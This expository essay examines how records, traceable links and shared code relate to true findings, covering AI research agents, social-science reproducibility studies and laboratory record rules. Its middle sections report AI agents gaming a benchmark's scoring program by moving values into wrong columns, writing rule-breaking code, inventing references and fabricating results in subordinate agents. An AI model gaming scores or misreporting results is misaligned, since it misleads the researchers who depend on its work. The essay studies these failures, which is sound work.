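These four cases don't show how common either kind of error is, because people write only about the errors they catch. OPERA's result was bound to attract scrutiny, because neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies, and OPERA reported a difference more than 10,000 times larger. Luo had earlier values to compare with his own. But OPERA's two timing faults had opposite effects on the measured speed, and if they had been the same size, the neutrinos would have appeared to travel at the speed of light. The physicists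 would have published the expected answer with the same careful tables, and probably nobody would have checked the connector.

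## Automated research whose claims can be traced and are still wrong

Some research agents now link every sentence of their reports to a source, which may be a line in a log, a script or a published article. Few human authors make their claims this easy to trace. But a working link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence, or that the sentence is true.

Suppose the tablet laboratory's agent writes that the tablets contain 50 mg of drug and cites line 212 of its log. The claim is linked to evidence if line 212 exists and a reader can open it. The evidence supports the claim if the line records that result for those tablets. If the line holds the result for another batch, the link works but the claim has no support. The claim is true if the tablets contain 50 mg.

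A well-supported claim can still be false, like the figure from the ten unusually strong tablets. A claim can also be true without a link to any source, for example if the model reproduces the right figure from its training data.

Software can check a link by looking up the cited line. To check whether the line supports the claim, someone has to compare the two, and may need to know the subject. In the damp powder example, line 212 does give 50 mg, so only a reader who thought to ask about purity would doubt that it supports the claim. Finding out whether the claim is true usually takes evidence from outside the record.

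### Google's Chain-of-Evidence standard

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose Chain-of-Evidence, a standard for research by AI systems. They compare it to ACID, the four properties that make a database transaction reliable. Both specify what the finished product must be like but not how to build it. Meng and Pfister (2026) divide the standard into completeness and correctness in *Science One Framework*, Google's announcement that July. Completeness means that every claim has a recorded chain of evidence, and correctness means that each chain supports its claim, but a claim could meet both requirements and still be false.

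Completeness here applies only to the claims in the paper, not to the work behind them. An agent could run fifty analyses, report only the best one, link it properly and still pass. Dr Hack's subgroup result, which leaves out ten failed measures, could pass in the same way.

The standard sets a different requirement for each of four types of claim:

- For a citation, the cited work must exist and must agree with what the paper says about it.
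- A number must trace back to a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A description of the method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from the other claims by reasoning that a reader can verify.

Google also built a research agent to meet the standard, called ScientistOne in the paper and the Science One Framework in the announcement. It takes its references from a scholarly database instead of the model's memory, and reads up to 100 papers in full on each topic. Before writing the draft, it tags each factual claim with the evidence for it, and later compares the draft with those tags.

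To compare ScientistOne with other agents, Meng and colleagues designed an audit that works on finished papers and their code. It has four checks:

1. Score verification reruns the submitted program on the benchmark's official scoring software and compares the result with the score in the paper. It allows a difference of 1%, or more if the score varies from run to run.
2. For specification violations, a language model reads the code five times to see whether it breaks the rules of the task, for instance by storing the answers to known test cases. A paper fails if at least three of the five readings find a violation.
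3. Reference verification looks up every entry in the bibliography in several scholarly databases.
4. For method-code alignment, a language model judges whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code. Missing details are acceptable, but a fundamentally different algorithm is not.

Five systems, including ScientistOne, each wrote 15 papers, three on each of five problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud data centres. All the systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

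| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

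The scores column leaves out one problem because its score depends partly on the computer's speed. AI Scientist-v2's built-in instructions are written for training a machine-learning model, which these problems did not involve, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking and methods. They had to adapt all four rival systems to the benchmark themselves, so the systems' own developers might have got better results.

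Some of the failures involved numbers that could be traced to a record. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. The higher number was in the system's records, but it came from a side experiment on a modified version of the program. A reader who traced it would find an exact match and would have to notice that it belonged to different code. Three other papers by the same system took a score from the wrong experiment, and one of those errors made the program look worse than it was. A DeepScientist paper treated a cost metric, where lower is better, as a score where higher is better, so a worse result looked like an improvement.

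Google's announcement contains a similar mistake. Meng and Pfister write that the rival systems often described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when their code was a simple heuristic. In the full paper, that phrase comes from the one ScientistOne manuscript that failed the check on methods. That manuscript's code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The general point is still fair, since the rivals had more papers whose code didn't match the method described.

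### What the audit leaves open

The audit checks only that a cited work exists. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a paper can cite a real article for a claim that does not appear in it, and that checking this properly would mean comparing each sentence with the relevant passage of its source. When ScientistOne writes a paper, it uses a language model to check whether the abstract of the cited article supports the sentence, but the audit does not test how often that model is right.

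No check covers conclusions either. ScientistOne's records allow one further test, which compares each number in a paper with the log line the paper cites for it. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched to within 5%, and at most four of the other twelve were real errors. This is an impressive result for the links, but the test checks only the number in a sentence, so a paper that presented a drawback as a benefit could pass it.

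An automated reviewer, also built on a language model, would have accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers and no more than two from any other system. The nine rejections included papers with exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which ScientistOne's checks do not reliably catch. Across all five systems, the most common criticisms were that the papers did not compare their methods with published ones, or that they tested a stand-in for the real system. An automated reviewer's judgments are weak evidence of quality, but these criticisms concern the research itself, and better links between claims and evidence would not resolve them.

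The audit also depends on having a program that can score each solution, and that program can miss errors. One of the five problems is to rearrange a table before a language model reads it row by row. If successive rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse work it has already done, so the score rewards shared beginnings. The scoring program checks the number of rows and the total number of characters, but not whether each value is still in its own column. A solution can therefore raise its score by moving values under the wrong headings, such as by putting some prices in a product column.

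Three of the five systems, including ScientistOne, found this trick independently. Only one of the five readings of ScientistOne's code flagged the problem, so the table above counts its paper as clean. The paper's score was linked to a real run, and a rerun reproduced it, but the program had scrambled the data table.

On this problem, the share of ScientistOne's candidate solutions that gamed the score with tricks like this rose from about zero with 100 scored attempts to about 50% with 200 and about 70% with 500. These figures are rough because they come from single runs. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks reported, but Meng and colleagues did not estimate how many failures the checks missed, and they expect the true rates to be higher.

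They say verification would be harder in fields such as biology and materials science, because a claim may rest on laboratory work and no program can score the answer. Agents already work in both fields.

### How often Kosmos was right

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the company Edison Scientific that analyses scientific data, much of it biological. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it alternates between analysing the data and reading the literature for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its final reports cites a published paper or a notebook that contains the code and its output.

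To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists with relevant expertise to judge them. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or to confirm it in the literature, and they found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate depended heavily on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
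|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Synthesis statements interpret the data and the literature together, so they resemble the "conclusions" in Google's standard. There were only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Because the scientists never opened the links, their verdicts are closer to a measure of whether the statements are true than of whether the cited notebooks support them. They might have accepted a statement that its notebook doesn't establish, or rejected one that follows from a bad analysis in its notebook. Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the wrong statements had a faulty link and how many had a faulty source.

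In one of the reports, Kosmos calculated correctly but drew a conclusion that the calculation didn't support. It received measurements of chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of which had cooled to a state resembling hibernation that protects the brain from injury. It found that cooling mainly affected nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Cells can make nucleotides from scratch or recycle old ones. Kosmos found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for making new ones, so it ruled out new production and attributed the change to recycling. But the data cannot settle the question, as Mitchener and colleagues point out, because they recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

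In another report, Kosmos looked for how a genetic variant protects people from type 2 diabetes. It used several databases to test whether any of 12 proteins that switch genes on or off control the five genes near the variant. One match had a P-value of 0.042, and Kosmos built its explanation around that protein. A second match had a P-value of 0.31. No correction for the number of tests appears in the description of this step, and even a simple correction for two tests would raise 0.042 to 0.084. Other evidence does connect one of the five genes to diabetes, so the explanation may still be partly right. The record helps here because it includes the second match, which a reader needs to judge the first.

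The team also tried to confirm two of the findings by giving Kosmos's data-analysis agent the same data and the claim, and asking it to test each claim in five separate runs. All ten runs supported the claims. These runs could reveal a slip in the original calculation but not a fault in the data, and an agent told what to look for may find it too easily. Tests on other groups' data were more informative. One finding, about gene activity in the brains of ageing mice, appeared again in an independent dataset, although the changes were smaller.

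A typical discovery in a Kosmos report consists of about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy rate, about five would be wrong. The links show where each claim came from, but Mitchener and colleagues write that "there exists no automated method to reliably evaluate if a claim is accurate", so someone who knows the field has to check them.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic compounds. Its software plans the experiments and interprets the results. In November 2023, its developers, led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder and working with Google DeepMind, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (71%). According to Chemistry World (2024), this took 17 days of independent operation.

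The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal contains regularly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays that reflect off them reinforce one another only at certain angles θ, which satisfy

nλ = 2d sin θ

where d is the distance between layers, λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and n is a whole number. The detector therefore records a pattern of peaks that depends on the crystal's structure. To interpret it, chemists usually start with a likely structure, calculate the pattern it would give, and adjust the structure until the two patterns agree. They call this Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab used AI to do it.

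Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after the article appeared. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a fuller critique (Leeman et al., preprint, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

They had two main objections. The first was that the refinements were poor, which Palgrave put at "completely novice human level", and that the A-Lab had misidentified some products as a result. The second was that the A-Lab's predictions didn't account for disorder. In many inorganic crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random, but the calculations behind the predictions had assumed that each metal keeps to its own positions, because ordered structures are much easier to compute. Palgrave said that two-thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of compounds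 that chemists already knew in disordered form.

Diffraction can sometimes reveal the difference, because an ordered arrangement often produces extra peaks. The difference is harder to detect when the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, since they then scatter X-rays almost equally. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was on neither team, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's supposedly different products had identical diffraction patterns. In her view, the laboratory had made several variants of the same compound by swapping some of the atoms, and the software had counted each new composition as a new compound. She still thought the approach was very interesting and deserved prominent publication.

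The critics could make this case because they had the patterns. With only a list of 41 formulas and the software's results, they could have questioned whether the compounds were new, but not whether the A-Lab had made them. They also had to know about disorder, which the software did not account for.

Ceder replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve by itself. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment but a weaker one of the claims about the 41 compounds, because a reader who wants to know whether a compound exists will prefer the better refinement.

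Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published a correction, *Author Correction*, in 2026 (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026, *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands in labs*). They report that they reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. The reanalysis confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes. For the other four, diffraction alone could not show whether the compound was present, so the authors removed them from the total. They also removed a compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which would explain why the correction starts from 40 compounds rather than 41. With 36 successes, the success rate is a little over 60%.

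Szymanski and colleagues write that readers had misinterpreted the original claim of novelty, and that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The platform's records can support this narrower claim, because anyone with the training data can search it for a compound, but establishing that a compound is new to science requires a search of the wider literature by someone who would recognise a disordered version of the same material.

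The correction and the critique are therefore partly compatible, because the A-Lab may have made 36 of its targets even if none of them was new to science. The critics were right that the article had not established novelty, and the authors in effect conceded this in the correction. It is less clear whether the A-Lab identified its products correctly. Outside reviewers examined the authors' new analysis, but the correction does not discuss disorder, and a product can have the intended composition without the ordered structure that the software predicted.

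The original claim has also persisted. Leonel da Silva and colleagues tell the A-Lab story as a warning, but then cite "Szymanski et al. (2023)", the label they also use for the A-Lab article, as a compelling example of people and AI together confirming previously unreported compounds. If both citations refer to that article, an audit that checks only whether references exist would pass the second one.

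### Two papers that their expert reviewers rejected

The A-Lab's critics volunteered, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recruited expert judges before they began. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them. They gave each paper's central question to an agent, which could not look up the answer. Researchers from each group, who had already spent months on the problem, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

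The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional computing credit. They did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The people running the study fixed one bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

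The agents also kept good records, supplying code to reproduce every result and a single script that reran everything. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the model's raw output, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more impressive. Subordinate agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

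The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". He thought the agent had picked the five main personality traits by hand, had too little training data and had used a measure that might be circular.

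The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent tried several ways of using signals from inside the model. When they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a huge leap and a "'proof by example' fallacy".

Some invented numbers show how large the leap is. Suppose that one in ten of the signals a researcher might reasonably try would work. If the agent tries six at random, the probability that all six fail is

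0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so the agent would see nothing but failures more than half the time, even though useful signals exist. The experiments support the claim that these six signals failed, provided each test was good enough to detect a success. They give little support to the claim that every signal would fail.

An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made the same objection, writing in its final review of the paper that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". In both projects, the agents responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have designed a stronger experiment or started again. They had the means to do so, since the agent working on tables had dropped all its initial approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

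Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the reviewers' objections are specific enough for other experts to check against the papers, and the AI reviewers raised many of them too.

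Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset to work with, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. It stated its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly, but its experiments were again too small to support a strong conclusion.

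## Whether findings with shared data and code hold up better

In April 2026 *Nature* published four studies that tested large samples of published social science findings. Between them, they tested whether findings were reproducible (the same data and analysis gave the same result), robust (other reasonable analyses agreed) and replicable (new data agreed). Findings with shared data and code were clearly more reproducible. There is much less evidence on whether they were also more robust or replicable.

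### Papers that nearly all shared their data

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, by Brodeur and colleagues, covers 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Small teams reran the analyses and reproduced about 85% of the results.

The teams then changed the analyses in ways they considered reasonable, such as adding control variables or leaving out outliers. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. The figure was 78% when a team redefined the main explanatory variable, but only 45% when it redefined the outcome. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of its published size.

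The teams also found coding errors, or mismatches between the code and the article, in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial problems such as a missing software package. Not all the errors affected the conclusions, but some were serious, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a main treatment variable with the wrong labels. An article with errors like these can still be perfectly reproducible. The true proportion is probably higher, because many authors did not share the raw data that would reveal further mistakes.

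Six groups of analysts then used these results to study which factors were associated with robustness. Among the significant results, robustness did not appear to depend on whether authors had provided raw data, partly processed data or the code that cleaned it. This is weak evidence about whether sharing itself matters, because nearly all the articles came with cleaned data and the code for their results. About 30% also came with the raw data and cleaning code, so the analysts were comparing authors who had shared a lot with authors who had shared even more. They had almost no articles without shared data, where a difference would be most likely to appear.

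The sample was also small for this comparison, since thirty per cent of 110 articles is only 33. If the estimates in each article either all held up or all failed, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 18 percentage points between those 33 articles and the other 77. Estimates within an article are not that closely related, so the real margin is narrower, but a modest benefit could still have gone unnoticed.

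Raw data also give a team more ways to challenge a finding. Some teams could not carry out certain checks because they had only the cleaned data. Suppose that 80% of estimates from articles with raw data survive the usual checks, against 72% for other articles. Suppose too that a fifth of the checks on the articles with raw data rebuild the outcome variable, and that 45% of estimates survive those. The overall rate for these articles is then

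0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 45% = 73%

so the two groups look almost identical, even though one of them does better on the checks that both went through.

Among the teams doing the checking, those with more coding experience found lower robustness. Brodeur and colleagues think the overall robustness rate would probably have been below 72% if every team had been equally expert.

### What sharing does for reproducibility

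The SCORE programme's sample included many more papers without shared data. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals, most of which did not then require authors to share anything. They obtained the authors' data for only 24% of the papers, but could rebuild the dataset from its original sources for some others. Of the 143 papers they tested, about 54% reproduced precisely and 74% reproduced at least approximately, meaning that effects came within 15% of the original and P-values within 0.05.

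The results depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The top and bottom rows below come from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The middle row comes from Miske and colleagues' accepted manuscript, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones.

| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
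|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| The authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| A dataset rebuilt from its sources | 38% | 11% |

Much of this large difference reflects how much harder it is to reproduce a result without the code. An analyst who lacks it has to guess at any step the article leaves out, and a wrong guess can make a correct result look irreproducible. Miske and colleagues say that a failed reproduction doesn't mean the finding is wrong.

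In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tried to reproduce a published analysis of survey data in which an income of 999,996 meant that the person had not answered. Neither the article nor its supplement explained how the original authors had handled this value or made three other choices about the sample. The agents made different choices, and their samples varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. The original authors' archived code shows all four choices. It is hard to see how anyone could have determined them without that code, though it cannot show that the choices were good.

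Reproducibility was also higher in journals that required authors to share data, where 70.5% of the tested papers reproduced precisely, compared with 40.3% in journals with no rules on sharing or checking. Miske and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Authors who know that others will see their files may analyse the data more carefully, which would make their findings more accurate. Or they may just keep tidier files. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

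If the papers that nobody could test count as failures, only 17.5% of the 600 papers reproduced at least approximately. That figure measures how much of the literature outsiders could verify with the effort SCORE made. The share of papers that report their results accurately is probably closer to 74%, since many of the untested papers would presumably have passed.

### Other analyses and new data

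*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's study of robustness. The researchers took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the data to at least five analysts per claim, who each chose the analysis they thought best. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

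All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If each of five reanalyses had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22% of claims (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), so the disagreement was somewhat concentrated in particular claims. The analysts unanimously supported nearly half the experimental claims but less than a third of the observational ones, perhaps because experiments leave analysts fewer choices.

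The estimates varied more than the conclusions. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, and 57% gave one within 0.20. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results, and reviewers' assessments gave no evidence that poor statistics explained the variation.

This study can't show whether shared data make a finding more robust, because the analysts needed data for every claim they tested. SCORE had also tried to reproduce most of the papers beforehand and dropped those that failed, so the 74% describes findings that had already passed one kind of check. The analysts could also read the original article, which may have led some of them to use similar methods.

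Replication comes closer to testing whether a finding is true, because new data can expose errors in the old data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers. About 49% replicated, meaning that the new data gave a statistically significant result with the original pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples do not explain the failures well, since the typical replication had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Some decline in effect size was to be expected, because the programme chose only positive results, which studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to produce.

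The 49% also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, so the original result is tested partly against the data that produced it.

A successful replication does not show that the original claim was right, because both studies may share a confounding factor or a faulty measure. A failed replication isn't conclusive either, since the new study may differ from the old one in some way that matters.

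There is little sign that papers replicate more often in fields where data sharing is more common. Miske and colleagues obtained authors' data for 54% of papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education. In the replication study, 52% of papers replicated in political science, 43% in economics and 63% in education. Education had the least available data and the highest replication rate, but that rate comes from only 13 papers, and chance could easily account for the differences between the fields. A better test would compare papers with and without shared data that are in the same field and use similar methods.

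### How closely the three measures are related

Papers that pass one of these tests do not reliably pass the others. The Center for Open Science describes reproducibility, robustness and replicability as "only modestly correlated" in SCORE's data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a preprint by Abatayo and colleagues, gives the correlations in its abstract as 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, without labeling the pairs. According to the abstract, the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong, because the choice of papers for the robustness study depended partly on whether they had reproduced.

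Correlations of this size can mean quite different things in practice. The table shows what each coefficient would imply if it described two pass-or-fail tests with the rates in SCORE's samples, where 74% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 49% replicated.

| Correlation | Reproducible papers that replicate | Other papers that replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 58% | 24% |
| −0.04 | 48% | 52% |
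| −0.23 | 42% | 68% |

If the correlation were 0.30, a successful rerun would be useful evidence, although 42% of the reproducible papers would still fail to replicate. With either of the other correlations, a successful rerun would give no reason to expect replication. Such estimates are also imprecise. Even with 100 papers put through both tests, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way.

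Reproducibility is useful despite the weak correlation, because a reader who cannot reproduce a number does not know whether the article reports it correctly. But predicting whether new data will agree requires other evidence, and most of the indicators that *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared with the three measures were not much help. The median strength of those associations was 0.08.

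### One dataset, many teams

Many-analyst studies give several teams the same data and question. If every team documents its work completely and their answers still conflict, missing records don't explain the conflict.

In the best-known example, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts that 20 teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because failing to find significant evidence of bias does not show that there is none. The conflict was sharper in Breznau and colleagues (2022), where 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even on whether the effect was positive or negative. If two teams estimate the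 same quantity and get opposite signs, at least one of them is wrong, even if both documented their work thoroughly.

Results also varied substantially when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave one brain-imaging dataset to 70 teams. In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market was working. The spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty that a single team would report. If the two sources of uncertainty are equal and independent, the combined uncertainty is √2 times what a team reports, so its margin of error should be about 40% wider. Nobody could learn the size of the spread from one team's record, because it contains only that team's choices.

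Accounts of these studies differ on whether researchers' opinions influence their results. Bertran and colleagues cite the red-card and immigration studies as finding no strong link between analysts' prior beliefs and their results. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that, using the same data, researchers who opposed immigration tended to conclude that it reduces support for the welfare state, while those who favoured it tended to conclude the opposite.

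### Thousands of AI analysts

Studies like these take a lot of labor. The finance project took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. AI agents can now do something similar in hours, and several groups have tried it.

Bertran and colleagues ran almost 5,000 analyses with four language models from 2025. They used three datasets: the red-card data, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American surveys on television news and political opinion. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so results could not differ because agents interpreted the question differently. A separate AI auditor then read the complete log of every run.

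The logs helped the auditor reject a third of the runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. But the approved runs still disagreed. For the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which other factors to control for and whether to combine election years.

The instructions also had a large effect. Some agents received a neutral prompt, while others read that the hypothesis was implausible or plausible. Two more groups were told to look for support, and one of these was explicitly encouraged to try analyses until something worked. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with that encouragement than with the prompt calling the hypothesis implausible, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming experiment. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the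 prompt encouraging repeated attempts, against 23% with the neutral one, but the prompts still shifted the results among the runs it approved. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that agents playing analysts with opposing beliefs often reached opposite conclusions, in four fields from political science to biology.

When analyses take little effort, researchers can also easily run several and publish only one that supports their hypothesis. If 30% of runs support a hypothesis, someone who makes five independent runs has an 83% chance of getting at least one that does, and an auditor may find nothing wrong with that run's log.

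To repeat an agent's analysis, a reader needs the code it wrote, because the prompt and the model's settings are not enough. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one data-analysis task and found that repeated runs with identical settings gave different output. A list of an agent's main choices can also leave out an important decision. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit the categories the researchers had prepared, and in one example an uncategorised decision changed the conclusion.

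### Agreement by imitation

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the finance project's design with 150 agents, all running versions of Anthropic's Claude. The agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trades in a large American share fund. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The agents nearly agreed on how the gap between buying and selling prices changed. The median estimate was a fall of 6.2% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned only 0.4 percentage points. For trading volume, the median was a rise of 5.8% a year, and the middle half spanned 10.7 points. Almost all of that spread came from the choice between counting volume in dollars and counting it in shares. Among agents who made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. Both counts are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things, because dollar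 volume also rises with the share price.

Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the agents' estimates closer together. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. The estimates moved much closer after the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to the agents copying one another's methods. A reader who saw only the final reports might mistake the agreement for strong confirmation. The agents had also explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams, so even the spread of their first estimates probably understates how far reasonable analysts could differ.

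### Ten papers that all reproduced

The same study used agents to test ten published papers from a leading management journal. All ten came with data and code, and the agents reproduced every paper's original estimates. One agent then listed the choices an analyst could reasonably have made, another discarded the options it judged invalid, and a third ran the remaining combinations. A conclusion held up under a combination if the effect kept its direction and remained statistically significant.

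Each paper's main conclusions held in between 0% and 78% of the valid combinations of choices, and in less than half for eight of the ten papers. Conclusions most often failed because the effect lost statistical significance, while its direction usually held. The published articles largely omitted the choices that did the most to overturn a conclusion.

These survival rates are far lower than the 74% agreement among Aczel and colleagues' analysts, partly because the tests differ. Each human analyst had the original article and chose one analysis, whereas the agents ran every combination, including some that few people would choose. The agents also decided which statistical methods were valid, and in three papers they rejected the authors' own main choice. A specialist might agree with the authors, so the percentages are more useful for identifying which choices need examining than for estimating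 how likely each conclusion is to be true.

Gao and Xiao could run these tests only because the authors had shared their data and code. In five of the ten papers, the authors described their result as robust, but their own data did not support that claim.

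## Disputes over treating good records as a mark of good evidence

Many social scientists can still choose whether to share their files, but laboratories that test the safety of drugs and pesticides must by law keep detailed records. Regulators have at times treated compliance with the record-keeping rules as a reason to believe one study over another, and this affected what they told the public about the safety of bisphenol A, a chemical found in food packaging. Researchers who analyse interviews have also argued over whether an audit trail makes their findings more credible.

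### Rules written after a fraud

According to *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development*, US inspectors in the 1970s found that laboratories testing new drugs on animals had replaced animals that died during a study without recording it, used blood results from other studies as a control group, and altered raw data to suit the final report. The worst case was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest private testing firms. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) recount in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the US Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the firm's tests. The fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States, and three men from the firm went to prison.

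The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and the Environmental Protection Agency issued similar ones in 1983. Laboratories have to write down their procedures, train their staff, submit to inspections and keep all their raw data, so that someone else can reconstruct the study. This is a sensible defence against the kind of fraud the inspectors found, because a technician who has to log every death cannot easily replace a dead rat with a healthy one.

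Separate test guidelines specify which organs to examine and how many animals to use. Regulators usually want studies to follow both sets of rules, and people on both sides of the later dispute often wrote as if the two sets were the same.

### Bisphenol A and the positive control

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It weakly imitates the hormone estrogen. By 2008 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had declared it safe at the levels people consume, and the FDA had reached the same conclusion in a draft assessment. Both relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules. They gave much less weight to hundreds of university and government studies, many of which reported harm to animals at low doses.

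Myers and his 35 co-authors objected that GLP does not cover the quality of a study's design or the sensitivity of its measurements. They concentrated on a large mouse study led by Rochelle Tyl of RTI, a research institute in North Carolina. It included a positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to have an effect, which shows whether the experiment can detect one. Tyl used estradiol, a natural estrogen, at roughly 100 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight a day. Myers and colleagues argued that many effects require about 1,000 times as much BPA as estradiol. If the mice needed 100 µg of estradiol before they responded, they would need about

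100 µg × 1,000 = 100,000 µg of BPA

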